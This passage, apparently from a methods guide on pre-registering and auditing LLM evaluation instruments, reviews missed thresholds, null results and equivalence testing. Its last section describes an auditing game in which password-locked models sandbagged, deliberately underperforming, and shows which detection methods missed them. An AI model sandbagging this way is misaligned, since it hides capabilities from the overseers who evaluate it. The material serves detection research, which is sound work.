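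Anichkov and colleagues didn't test the reverse case, in which acceptable answers are paired with substitute clauses that they break, so a judge that returned "no violation" whenever a clause looked irrelevant would also pass. They designed the test after the main data collection and report it as post hoc, but they fixed the cut-off before running the decisive comparison.

### Making the record hard to alter

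A plan is useful to readers only if they can tell that nobody changed it later. Teams record their plans in several ways, which provide different evidence that the plan is unchanged.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint. Anyone with the published hash can check whether a file matches the original, but the hash doesn't show when the file was written. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses "pre-registered" for predictions saved with a hash and a timestamp in the project's own repository, and states that no third party holds them.

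A version-control tag is a label for one saved state of a project's files. It makes later changes easy to see, but authors control the dates and can rewrite the history. Zhang combined a tag with a hash in the plan's header and an automatic check that rejects any edit that makes the plan stop matching the hash. This stops accidental or silent edits, but someone who controls the repository could replace the file and the hash together. Automatic checks can also fail without anyone noticing. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports that its program for enforcing the plan was never connected to the project and that there is no evidence it ever ran.

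An external registry, such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, stores the plan with a date that the authors don't control. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) combined a registered plan, a saved version of the code and a hash for one of its studies. The registration was under embargo until the paper appeared, which kept the plan private while preserving its date.

| Record | Shows that the text is unchanged | Provides an independent date |
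|---|---|---|
| Hash kept by the authors | Yes, if readers trust the stored hash | No |
| Version-control tag | Yes, if nobody has rewritten the history | Only if an outsider holds a dated copy |
| External registry | Yes | Yes |

Even registering a plan doesn't prove that the authors had no data at the time, because they could have run the test privately and written the plan to fit the results. To rule this out, a study needs evidence that its data dates from after the plan.

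Bronder (2026) tried to provide such a link in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, a July preprint. A language model plays a text adventure and declares its quest complete, unreachable or not yet decidable. The game program determines the correct answer, so no judge is necessary. Bronder committed the rules for the second series of games to the repository at 01:35:01 UTC on 9 July, and the main run started 18 seconds later. The run's log contains that commit's identifier and shows no uncommitted changes. To fake the order, someone would have to fabricate hours of game logs as well as change a date.

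The 18 seconds are evidence that the run used the committed rules, but not that Bronder had seen no relevant data. An earlier series had already used four of the same game maps. Bronder drafted the rules for the first series while it was running, though before reading any games, and completed the formal approval for the second series afterwards. A smaller experiment in the second series ran with uncommitted changes. Bronder discloses all of this, admits that the authors controlled the timestamps, and plans to use a third-party registry for the next series.

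*Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) has a similar record, with one registration made 38 seconds before the first paid call to a model. Readers can compare the registration files with a log of every call, but the authors supplied both sets of timestamps.

### Writing the conclusions in advance

Even with fixed thresholds, authors are free to describe a failure as "promising" or "partial support". Panossian (2026) removed much of this freedom in an August preprint, *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*. Panossian gave two OpenAI models descriptions of five psychological theories and asked them to turn each into a program. The descriptions had the same content, but some were in connected prose and others had labelled instructions. Panossian predicted that the labels would make the two models' programs behave more alike.

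The plan specified what the paper could say for each possible outcome. If every criterion passed, Panossian could use two prepared statements and nothing stronger. If the study ran properly but any criterion failed, the paper had to state that "the registered renderer-effect hypothesis was not supported under the frozen SPECFORM conditions", list every failed criterion, and give the estimates. (SPECFORM is the study's name, and a renderer is one of the two formats.) If the study broke an execution rule, the paper had to call the study invalid and draw no conclusion.

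To show that the data came after the plan, Panossian had the plan independently timestamped, then used a future value from the public random-number service of NIST, the US standards institute, to decide which descriptions got which format. Nobody could have known this assignment when the plan was sealed, so nobody could have run the same experiment beforehand.

The study passed only 19 of 108 criterion evaluations, so the sentence written in advance for failure applied. One measure of similarity improved by 0.517 (p = 0.001) under one method of analysis, but by only 0.069 under the other, below the required 0.15. Without a sentence fixed in advance, researchers could have made the 0.517 improvement their headline.

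However, the plan didn't remove every judgment. In the second half of the study, three calculations timed out and Panossian repeated them, which broke a rule that allowed only one attempt. Under the registered table, breaking that rule made this half invalid, and the software labelled it invalid. Panossian instead reports it as a valid negative result, because the calculations were interrupted before the program read any data for them. The argument is reasonable, but the plan was supposed to prevent authors from deciding afterwards whether a broken rule was serious. A better rule would have allowed repeats after technical failures that could not affect the data.

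### Objections to pre-registration

Registering one's own plan arguably proves little. A dishonest team can get around most of the records described above, and even an honest team can write a plan so vague that any result passes. A team can also register ten studies and publish only the one that worked. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* cites earlier work that recommends registered reports for this problem. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the results exist, and a journal can commit to publishing the study whatever the results.

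Pre-registration guards against honest self-deception as well as deliberate fraud. After seeing the data, a team can sincerely persuade itself that the length-controlled figure was never the important one, and a dated plan lets the team and its readers see that change. The protection is much stronger when the test data can't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* used 14 existing models as a pilot, registered its plan on AsPredicted on 25 March 2026, and tested it on six models that came out later. The plan defined which new models would qualify, so they couldn't be chosen freely afterwards. An evaluation team could use the same design for its held-out models, though it would have to wait for new releases.

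Another objection is that companies change the models they host, so a plan may describe a model that no longer exists by the time of the test. A plan can partly address this by naming an exact version and specifying what to do if it changes. Zhang's program compared the model identifier in every reply with the registered one and stopped if they differed. *What Does a Harness Repair?* allowed one change of hardware and driver before the first replication run and stopped the series after any later change.

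However, a model's behaviour can change even when its name doesn't. Anichkov and colleagues sent the same requests to their models repeatedly at temperature 0 and got exactly the same text on only 3 of 420. The hosting service also affected results. With one set of open model weights, 25.4% of answers were cut short through a provider and none on a local machine. A team can run its judge locally, as Anichkov and colleagues did, but it often has to test hosted models. It should then repeat a fixed set of requests at the start and end of the study, with a registered limit on how much the results may change.

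If the instrument changes too, the team also needs to rerun the old version. After Bronder added "not yet decidable" to the answers a player could give, the number of games in which players claimed the quest was complete or unreachable fell from 38 of 40 to 7 of 40 on the same four maps. Players chose the new option in 28 games, so it probably explains most of the drop. But the two versions ran at different times, and Bronder acknowledges that a change by the model's provider could have contributed.

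The third objection is that early work needs exploration, and a team that fixes its plan too soon may have to keep using a bad instrument. This happened to Anichkov and colleagues, who could not correct their judge's handling of quotations once they had frozen it. The usual solution is to explore freely on development models and register a plan only for the final test. *Visible but Not Avoided* made ten pilot calls to check that its software read the replies correctly, then excluded them from every analysis.

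A plan can also leave limited room for choice. After one of its methods failed a check, *From Plato to Aristotle* used a dated amendment that allowed a new choice from at most four listed alternatives. If a team finds a serious flaw during the test, it can follow Zhang's rule by leaving the original plan in place and publishing a new version that flags the change. The team can still report unpredicted results as exploratory. Bronder, for example, noticed that players made more false claims when the narrator gave their remaining budget as a plain number than when it described a fading lantern, and labelled this a hypothesis for the next series to test.

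## Cases in which the pre-registered thresholds were not met

A pre-registered threshold is useful only if the team accepts the result when its instrument misses it. In four preprints from 2026, an instrument missed at least one threshold that the authors had set in advance. Independent researchers wrote two of them, a pair of authors wrote the third, and the fourth is a company's report on its own product. None of the authors had filed a plan with an outside registry before collecting the data.

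### Rankings that changed on repetition

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) set out to test whether a language model can tell from part of a worked solution whether the final answer will be right. GPT-4o-mini wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. A second model, the observer, saw a problem and the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a solution's steps, then gave a probability that the answer was correct. A program checked the answers, so the reference labels didn't depend on a judge. The observer never gave stable results, which the plan required before the main study could begin.

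The observer was Qwen3.7-Plus on a shared endpoint, a hosted service that runs many customers' requests on the same servers. Zhu and Zhang tried three versions of it.

| Version | How the observer answered | Gate | Result | Calls with a response |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| First | One letter, A or B, for "correct" or "incorrect" | Median rank correlation between repeats of at least 0.90 | −0.632 | 1,814 of 1,816 |
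| Second | The same question with the letters both ways round, averaged | Median rank correlation between repeats of at least 0.90 | 0.400 | 3,312 of 3,312 |
| Third | A ranking of ten solutions | The same ranking for at least 99% of 100 repeated requests | 78% | 100 of 100 |

They count the first two versions as one campaign and the third as another. They treat the first result as exploratory because some configuration files from that period changed after the runs.

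In the first version, the score came from the model's probabilities for the letters A and B. When the meanings of the letters were swapped, the ranking of the four solutions tended to reverse. The model was biased toward one letter, and this bias differed between right and wrong solutions, so it altered the ranking as well as the scores. Asking each question both ways and averaging the answers largely removed the problem.

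The second version's scores were very stable, with half changing by less than 0.007 on repetition, well inside a separate limit of 0.03. But the rankings still changed, and 29 of 31 groups of solutions missed the gate. The main cause was the choice of problems. For about 84% of them, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was no difference in correctness to rank. If four correct solutions score 0.991, 0.992, 0.993 and 0.994, a change of up to 0.007 in each can put them in any order. In half the actual groups, the two closest scores differed by less than a billionth. More sampling would not have met the gate. In a simulation of a design with 500 samples for each score, or 748,000 calls, the observer failed in all 500 trials.

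For the third version, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests, waited at least 24 hours and sent the same requests again. Every response was in the correct format and every recorded detail about the service was the same, but 22 rankings were different. Getting a valid answer therefore does not show that the service would return the same answer again.

One plausible cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly alter a model's calculations. On a self-hosted server running another model, the share of well-formed rankings that changed rose from 1.3% to 10.8% when traffic was heavier. Traffic can therefore cause changes of nearly this size, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it did on the shared endpoint.

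### One set of rankings under three metrics

The 78% result would have looked much better with a different metric.

| Metric | Agreement on the same 100 repeated requests |
|---|---:|
| Whole ranking identical (registered) | 78 of 100, or 0.780 |
| Same top choice | 95 of 100, or 0.950 |
| Pairs of solutions in the same order | 4,436 of 4,500, or 0.986 |

Ten solutions form 45 pairs. If two neighbours in a ranking swap places, 44 of the 45 pairs keep their order, but the ranking as a whole no longer matches. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed by only one such swap.

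The other metrics can be reasonable. A system that uses only the best solution needs a stable top choice, and the order of the rest doesn't matter. But Zhu and Zhang had pre-registered agreement on the whole ranking as their metric, so they reported a failure and gave the other figures only to show how much the result depends on the metric. Neither 0.950 nor 0.986 reaches 0.99, so a team that wanted a pass would have had to lower the threshold as well as switch metrics. It could have done so easily, because the plan set no threshold for either metric and both figures sound high.

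They also kept the 22 changed rankings in the calculation and didn't take a majority vote over repeated calls. The plan included a fallback in which the observer would state its confidence in words, but a failed gate was not a permitted reason to use it.

Because the thresholds were not met, they make no claim about judging partial solutions, and they accept that their choice of problems caused much of the ranking failure. They also don't conclude that language-model judges are useless. In a later test with planted arithmetic errors, the judge ranked the correct solution above a wrong one in about 88% of 3,060 comparisons. Its success depended on the type of error rather than the size, and for one type it did worse than chance on the largest errors. An evaluation method can therefore miss a stability threshold and still distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

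The third gate was probably impossible to pass. In a follow-up, Zhu and Zhang sent the 100 requests ten times over two days. The median agreement was 0.805 between runs on the same day and 0.800 between runs on different days, so the overnight wait had made no difference. Four providers had medians between 0.74 and 0.88. Even the self-hosted server, with settings intended to remove this variation, reached only 0.987 when it was not busy. Failing a gate that every available instrument would fail gives no information about the one being tested. A pilot of about 1,000 calls would have revealed the problem before the project made its 52,988 attempts.

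The authors kept their plans and thresholds, with hashes, in their own archive. They set the 99% gate before repeating the requests, but they finalized the plan for an earlier stage of that campaign after seeing two development results. They disclose this and don't call the campaign fully pre-registered. When runs of the follow-up studies broke down, they wrote a new plan, started again and listed the abandoned data.

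### An audit of essay raters

In the next case, the thresholds were decision rules for a list of hypotheses. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an August preprint, tested 12 LLM judges as markers of student essays. All 12 scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam marked from 0 to 1,000, and 11 also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored each of its essays at least three times.

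The audit borrowed several measures from research on human examiners. Severity is how harshly a rater marks. Halo occurs when a rater's general impression influences separate marks, for instance when an essay gets a high mark for grammar because it is well argued. The audit measured agreement with people using weighted kappa, a version of kappa that gives larger disagreements more weight.

| Hypothesis | Result | Outcome |
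|---|---|---|
| H1: Judges differ in severity | Average marks ranged over 219 points | Supported |
| H2: Severity affects the ranking of judges | Changed to a description before the analysis | No test |
| H2b: Correcting for severity reverses the order of some judges | Largest reversal 0.029 in weighted kappa; 0.107 needed | Null |
| H3: Judges show more halo than trained people | Excess of 0.116; more than 0.10 needed | Narrow pass, later reversed |
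| H4: Severity differs between the two sets of essays | Five of 11 judges flagged | Exploratory |
| H5a: Judges give consistent marks | One or two scorings were enough for a reliability of 0.80 | Supported |
| H5b: Judges are as accurate as a second human rater | True for one of four sets of English essays | Not supported |
| H6: A new version changes severity but not agreement with people | True for none of five changes of version | Refuted |

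Sunkavalli gives the failed hypotheses as much space as the successful ones. Sunkavalli says the H2b test could detect only reversals of more than about 0.11, so the result doesn't rule out smaller ones. The preprint's practical advice goes slightly beyond that result in suggesting that choosing a judge and correcting its severity can be separate problems. The five best judges were within 0.031 of one another, so a reversal too small to detect could still change which one a school picks.

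The plan for H5b did not specify how many sets of essays a judge had to mark more accurately than a second human marker. Sunkavalli disclosed both readings and used the stricter one, so H5b counted as a failure rather than a possible partial success. H6 failed because the changes were easier to notice than expected. Severity shifted by 19 to 133 points in all five version changes, and agreement with people clearly shifted in four.

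The result for H3 shows why a narrow pass needs scrutiny. The judges' average halo was 0.264, compared with 0.148 for trained people, so H3 met its criterion by 0.016. But the judges' figure came from Portuguese essays with five marks each, and the human figure came from English essays with a different marking scheme. The human figure also averaged two very different groups, one with almost no halo and one with about as much as the judges.

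Sunkavalli therefore collected 7,700 more responses, in which the judges marked the same English essays on the same scheme as the people. The comparison reversed, and the median judge had a smaller halo than either human rater. On one set of essays, its halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the people. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved until someone runs a registered test on matching essays, and admits that a clear failure might not have prompted a second check.

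Sunkavalli also prepared for silent changes to the hosted models. Every judge was supposed to score the same 12 essays at the start of the study, at a change of day and at the end. A shift in the scores would have stopped the study. Only Claude Sonnet 4 failed this check, because the provider had withdrawn access and the service refused the requests. Any ordinary call would have revealed that, so the study doesn't show whether the repeated essays can detect a silent change.

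A later analysis suggests that 12 essays may be too few. Comparing scores on 20 essays detected four of the five known version changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

The frozen plan was in a repository that the author controlled, and every call to a judge has a later timestamp. The copy on the Open Science Framework dates from 28 August, after data collection, so it can't independently confirm that the plan came first. The author amended the plan once, after seeing summary figures from a 30-essay pilot but before calculating any statistics on the main data. An appendix lists the later deviations.

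### A judge of A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and compares how many visitors buy or sign up with each version. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a report from the company Squoosh, tested whether a judge can predict the winner from screenshots. The judge predicts the outcome of an experiment rather than a failure of a model, but the case is still relevant because the company recorded every threshold it missed and could compare the judges' agreement with each other to their agreement with an outside result.

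The judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which voted 16 to 20 times on each test. The main metric was kappa rather than accuracy, because always picking the new page would have been right on 76% of the tests in the collection. These are the main entries in the company's ledger:

| Date in 2026 | Experiment | Result | Recorded verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | First baseline, 67 tests | Accuracy came from the high share of new-page wins | Failed |
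| 27 May | Revised prompt | Missed its gates | Failed |
| 27 May | Restructured prompt | Passed its gates, but kappa stayed near 0 | Passed the gates, failed overall |
| 27 May | Automatic prompt optimisation | Prompts had memorised identifiers from the benchmark | Failed |
| 28 May | Optimisation with the leak fixed | Accuracy rose by 16.7 points on held-out tests | Passed three of four gates |
| 29 May | Further optimisation | Missed its held-out gate | Failed |
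| 8 June | Larger benchmark, 330 tests | Kappa 0.141 (0.034 to 0.248) | Weak skill |
| 9 June | Confident calls on held-out tests | Kappa −0.100 (−0.200 to 0.000) | Inconclusive |

A check of the labels used on 8 June showed that about 44% of the recorded winners came from A/B tests in which the difference between the pages was not statistically significant. On the significant tests alone, kappa was 0.108, with an interval from −0.049 to 0.264, so the weak skill found on that date could no longer be distinguished from chance. The company therefore withdrew the claim that its judge can predict winners in general.

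It then tested whether the judge did better when all its votes agreed. On the tests used for development, unanimous decisions had a kappa of 0.349. The held-out check used 109 other tests, and the judge was unanimous on 33. It was right on 25 of these (76%), but always picking the new page would have been right on 31 (94%).

The plan specified that a check this small could not confirm the earlier result and that a negative result would count as inconclusive, so the check could neither confirm nor refute the company's claim. The rule still seems fair, because the original page won only two of the 33 tests and the judge missed both. If the judge had got those two right and its other calls had stayed the same, kappa would have been 0.34 instead of −0.10.

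Dooskin also compared three panels that differed in model or prompt. Gemini 3 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed at a kappa of 0.74, and two Flash panels with different prompts agreed at 0.88. Each panel agreed with the actual winners at only about 0.2. When two panels were each unanimous, they always chose the same page. By the design-effect formula, 16 votes from one panel were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

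Human practitioners got similar results. When fifteen of them predicted the outcomes of 50 tests, they agreed with one another (kappa 0.53) but not with the actual outcomes (kappa −0.03). Dooskin suggests that judges and practitioners share conventional ideas about good web design, which would explain why agreement is a poor sign of accuracy here.

The ledger reflects the missed thresholds more accurately than the rest of the report does. It still includes a positive claim about confident calls, based on a looser rule that accepts a large majority instead of unanimity. On significant tests, this rule gave a kappa of 0.311, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.555. It was one of four settings examined on the same data, so the ledger labels it exploratory, and the feature is off by default. But the title states as fact that the judge can identify which of its own predictions are good, and the held-out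 check didn't support that. The company locked its plans in its own repository, and outsiders cannot rerun the study because the A/B tests are confidential.

### A reliability bar that no task cleared

*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, preprint, May 2026) presents five tasks that test how models judge their own knowledge and other people's reasoning. Each task had to reach raw agreement of at least 0.90 among people and a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.25.

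| Task | Raw agreement (0.90 needed) | Alpha (0.25 needed) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Calibration range | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge boundary | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Epistemic vigilance | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Reasoning-chain validation | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Confidence calibration | 0.54 | 0.02 |

Calibration range met the condition for alpha but not the one for raw agreement, so no task met all the conditions. Oliveira states this in the abstract and the list of limitations, but writes in a note to the main results that calibration range met them. Oliveira reclassifies the other four tasks as "diagnostic probes" and calls the whole instrument exploratory. The preprint doesn't use the pooled alpha of 0.32, which would have met the 0.25 condition only because of calibration range. It also drops a separate claim about human development, because the correlation with education had the opposite sign from the one predicted.

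The threshold may not have been a good test of reliability. The figures come from 69 people's answers to 30 questions, each scored as right or wrong. They therefore seem to measure how often people got the same questions right, rather than whether two markers would give the same answer the same score.

The main finding relies on one of the demoted tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score of eight models on confidence calibration (88) and the worst on calibration range (41). Confidence calibration measures whether a model is more confident on the questions it gets right. Calibration range scores the probabilities a model gives for 12 factual answers and deducts points if they hardly vary. Flash gave a confidence of 100% on 11 answers and 95% on the other. The 47-point gap between the two scores is hard to interpret because calibration range only partly met the pre-registered thresholds and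 confidence calibration fell far short, with an alpha of 0.02.

Oliveira argues that calibration range is enough, because Flash scored 28 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6 even without the deductions. That compares two models, and the preprint says elsewhere that such a comparison needs a panel of at least 20.

Marking errors also weaken the comparison. The program rejected two of Flash's answers only because of how Flash wrote a name, such as "Lord Ismay" instead of "Hastings Ismay". Applying the published formula to the published answers gives Flash 67 before deductions, not the reported 60. Accepting the two names would raise this to 83, close to Sonnet's 88. These errors may account for most of the difference in scores before deductions, but they don't explain the flat confidence.

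The reliability threshold was in the project's repository before the human data collection in March 2026, but the registration document is retroactive. Oliveira chose the settings for the deductions after seeing the data. Nine combinations of settings gave gaps of 30 to 56 points for Flash.

### Responding to a missed gate

Suppose a sycophancy instrument must flag at least 80 of 100 failing responses, and it flags 74. The team could lower the threshold to 70, arguing that 80 was only a round number. It could report an AUROC of 0.86 instead. Or it could drop ten of the 26 missed responses as borderline, which would raise the result to 74 of 90, or 82%.

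Any of these choices might have been reasonable before the test. Afterwards, the team has a reason to look only for changes that help, and it is unlikely to search the 74 flagged responses for borderline cases with the same care. The registered threshold no longer limits the chance that a poor instrument passes, because the team would have argued for other changes if the result had been different.

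In a legitimate response, the team first reports the registered result as a failure, then applies the consequence stated in its plan. It can add other metrics, as Zhu and Zhang did, if it doesn't use them to change the verdict.

The team can also narrow its claim. It can withdraw a claim without new evidence, as Anichkov and colleagues did when they stopped describing TenetBench as a measure of conformity with professional codes. But it needs evidence to make a narrower claim of success. Suppose the sycophancy instrument flagged 38 of 40 failing answers to factual questions but only 36 of 60 failing answers to requests for advice. Its validity for factual questions would be a hypothesis for the next test, because the team picked that category for its good result, and if the team looks at enough categories, one will probably do well by chance.

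Sometimes the threshold or the scoring was wrong. The 99% threshold for repeated rankings could not be reached, and "Lord Ismay" was a correct answer. The team should still report the original result, then explain the problem. If the scoring was wrong, the team should recheck every model's answers, including those the program accepted, and publish the scores before and after the correction. If the threshold could not be reached, the team can use a pilot to choose a better one, but the new threshold applies only to the next test.

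A late change that weakens a claim is less suspicious than one that rescues it. The second halo check, for example, changed a pass to an unresolved result. But a team that rechecks only its passes will tend to understate how well its instrument works, so it's better to plan the same checks whether the result is a pass or a failure.

### Retesting a revised instrument

The third legitimate response is to revise the instrument and test it again, which requires new held-out data. Suppose the sycophancy team reads the 26 missed responses and finds that 16 contain the phrase "you make a great point". After the team adds this phrase to the judge's prompt, the instrument flags 90 of the same 100 responses. This improvement is almost guaranteed, because the team wrote the change to catch those responses. The tested models may also use the phrase more often than other models do, so the retest needs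 new models as well as new prompts.

Zhu and Zhang followed this rule when they corrected the preference for one letter. They tried the correction on old data but didn't count the result as a pass. They then ran the second version on newly written solutions, where it failed because there was usually nothing to rank.

The new data also has to be unfamiliar to the team. The company's 109 held-out A/B tests were not used to set the rule for unanimous calls, but an earlier version of the judge had already scored about 103 of them. Dooskin discloses this as a limitation.

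Testing each revision on new data does not remove the effect of repeated attempts. An instrument with a true-positive rate of 0.75 has about a 15% chance of flagging at least 80 of 100 failing responses, which would meet a threshold of 0.80. If the team makes five revisions that don't help and tests each on new responses, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. Readers therefore need to know how many attempts there were, which the A/B-test ledger records. Requiring the lower limit of the 95% interval to meet the threshold also helps, because it keeps the chance that any of the five passes under 5%.

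The plan for a retest has to be as definite as the original plan. Oliveira plans to revise the tasks and test them on at least 20 models and 100 people. But the preprint gives two thresholds for bringing back the knowledge-boundary task, an alpha of 0.40 in one place and 0.25 in another. If the new result falls between them, Oliveira will have to choose a threshold after seeing it.

A retest also has to be large enough to give a conclusive result. Dooskin estimates that confirming the judge's unanimous calls would take at least 140 such calls, and describes a registered pilot on about 300 A/B tests from a partner company. If the panel is unanimous on 30% of these tests, as it was before, the pilot will produce only about 90 unanimous calls, and the result may be inconclusive again.

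## Reading and publishing negative results

A test gives a null result when it does not find the difference or effect it was designed to detect. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot to make it less sycophantic, and an instrument flags 13 of 100 conversations with the old version as sycophantic and 12 of 100 with the new one. The retraining may have changed nothing, but it is also possible that the instrument could not detect the change, that 100 conversations were too few, or that something went wrong during the run.

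### Four explanations for finding nothing

| Explanation | Check | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The instrument is insensitive | Run a known positive | Score a version instructed to flatter users |
| There is no difference to find | Inspect the baseline | Find out how often the old version flattered users |
| The sample is too small | Look at the interval | Calculate the range of changes that fit the data |
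| The run was faulty | Audit the execution | Check the logs, settings and missing responses |

Researchers call a test on a known positive a positive control. If the instrument flags only 12% of conversations with a chatbot instructed to flatter everyone, it is insensitive, and the original comparison provides no information about the retraining. If it flags 90%, it may still miss milder flattery, so the team also needs a weaker positive, such as a chatbot that flatters users in one conversation in five.

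The baseline limits how large an effect the team could have found. Suppose the instrument has a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. If it flags 13% of the old version's conversations, only about 4% of all the conversations are sycophantic, so even eliminating sycophancy would lower the flagged share only to 10%. A baseline can also be too high, as in Bloom's self-promotion test, where the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the model organism.

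The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 8, so the data are consistent with a large improvement, a large deterioration or no change.

To audit the execution, the team checks that requests reached the intended version, that no limit cut answers short and that the judge scored every response. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a broader check on a coding benchmark. The center reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 and fixed a few faults that its first large runs had exposed in the testing framework. Reproducing a known score is a positive control for the whole setup, but it can't reveal a mistake that both testers made.

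A team can check the logs and the interval first, since neither check requires new data. More than one explanation may be true. For example, the sample may be too small and the instrument may also be insensitive.

### Testing for equivalence

A team that fails to find a difference can't conclude that there is none. To claim that two versions are about the same, it needs an equivalence test. The team first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. It can claim equivalence only if the data rule out larger differences in both directions.

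The team runs two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, one tests whether the change is above −5 and the other whether it is below +5. Both are significant at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −5 and +5.

| Conversations per version | Flagged, old and new | Change (90% interval), in points | Conclusion |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% and 12% | −1 (−8.7 to 6.7) | Inconclusive |
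| 400 | 13% and 12% | −1 (−4.8 to 2.8) | Equivalent |
| 10,000 | 13% and 12% | −1 (−1.8 to −0.2) | Equivalent, but not identical |

With 10,000 conversations per version, an ordinary significance test would detect the difference, but that difference is too small to matter by the team's standard. With 100, both tests are inconclusive.

Equivalence tests need large samples. If both versions really had a flagged rate of 12.5%, a test with 400 conversations per version would establish equivalence only 38% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 750 conversations per version.

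The margin also has to allow for the instrument's errors. With the error rates above, a true difference of 5 points appears as a difference of only 3.5 points in flagged rates. The margin must therefore shrink to 3.5 points, and the result from 400 conversations no longer shows equivalence. Given enough data, an instrument that flagged sycophantic and honest responses equally often would make every pair of models appear equivalent, so a positive control is necessary even when an equivalence test succeeds.

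### The sandbagging game

If a model has a dangerous ability but sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, a test for that ability would give a false null result. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., December 2025) describes how researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations used a game between two teams to test methods for detecting sandbagging.

One team built five models. Two scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when the input contained a hidden password, which proved that they underperformed without it. The other three were benign, though some behaved oddly. The investigators didn't know which models were benign, but they could compare each one with a small model they knew to be benign.

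The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and use deception probes, which read a model's internal activity. They then had 80 more hours and could also train the models. To be correct, they had to be at least 90% confident that a sandbagging model was sandbagging, or at most 50% confident that a benign model was.

| Model | True status | Confidence in sandbagging, before training | After training |
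|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they considered Cedar the only model fit to deploy. They were most suspicious of Yew, which was in effect a copy of the benign model they were using for comparison. They had expected the test models to be more capable, so Yew's ordinary mistakes looked deliberate to them. Taylor and colleagues think the scoring rules also encouraged the investigators to exaggerate their confidence.

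Oak shows how a null result can mislead. In the second phase, the investigators trained Oak on reasoning and programming tasks, saw no improvement on the hacking puzzles and lowered their confidence. They didn't have time to train it on the puzzles. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

### Results for the ten methods

| Method | Result on the sandbagging models | Result on benign or unlocked models |
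|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar; raised some suspicion of Oak | Many false alarms |
| Prompts meant to raise scores | Raised Oak's score by 8 points on the puzzles; had little effect on Cedar | Some benign models improved more than Cedar |
| Having the model write the user's messages | No more self-incrimination than in benign models | Results varied between models |
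| Deception probes | High scores on Cedar across many tasks; no use on Oak | False alarms on Baobab and Maple |
| Sandbagging probes* | Detected Cedar on two tasks but not a third; missed Oak | The trusted model scored lower on those two tasks |
| Training on one example from the same test | Restored full performance in both | Baobab gained 10 points on science questions |
| Training on a different test | Worked on Cedar but not Oak | The trusted model gained 10 points |
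| Training against refusals | No improvement | No improvement |
| Adding noise to the model's weights* | Small, inconsistent improvements | Slightly smaller improvements |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Some suspicious internal features | A refusal feature in an ordinary model could look suspicious |

The researchers tried the methods marked with an asterisk only after the game, when they knew the answers, so these results are weaker evidence that the methods would have helped. The Oak result for training on the same test also comes from this later analysis.

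Training on one example worked best. The investigators chose a task that a model had struggled with, then trained the model repeatedly on a correct solution written by Claude. This restored the sandbagging models' performance, but it could also help a benign model that hadn't reached its full ability. A developer therefore can't tell from the improvement alone whether a model was sandbagging, though this doesn't matter if the developer only wants to know what the model can do.

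Even a large improvement from training doesn't show how much a model was sandbagging. The password raised Oak's score on the puzzles by only 13 points, far less than the training did.

As a positive control for their deception probes, the investigators told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe's scores rose as the model's test scores fell. One of the Oak probes failed this check, so the investigators ignored it, and later analysis confirmed that this was right. The Cedar probes gave the correct answer, but the investigators still didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

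The noise method shows why a positive control has to resemble the real failure. In models that had only been instructed to underperform, noise typically raised accuracy to about twice its normal level. On the tasks where Cedar and Oak sandbagged, it raised accuracy to an average of only 1.09 times the normal level, compared with 1.04 on tasks where models performed well. A positive control that used only instructed models would have made the method look much more sensitive than it was.

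### What five models can show

The game is good evidence that certain methods can fail. People spent many hours reading Cedar's transcripts and varying its prompts without detecting that it was sandbagging, so a model that passes those checks may still be sandbagging. The false alarm on Yew shows that suspicious-looking mistakes can be innocent.

Five models are too few to give useful error rates. In the first phase, the investigators detected one of two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. The exact 95% intervals are about 1% to 99% for the true-positive rate and 29% to 100% for the false-positive rate. Taylor and colleagues describe the investigators' performance as worse than chance, but someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one of the five right 19% of the time.

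A perfect result would have been limited evidence too, since a random ranking puts both sandbagging models on top one time in ten. The investigators did better in an earlier practice game with five simpler models, where they identified one of the two sandbagging models, had moderate suspicions about the other and raised no false alarms. The methods that failed in the main game therefore have some use against at least one kind of sandbagging.

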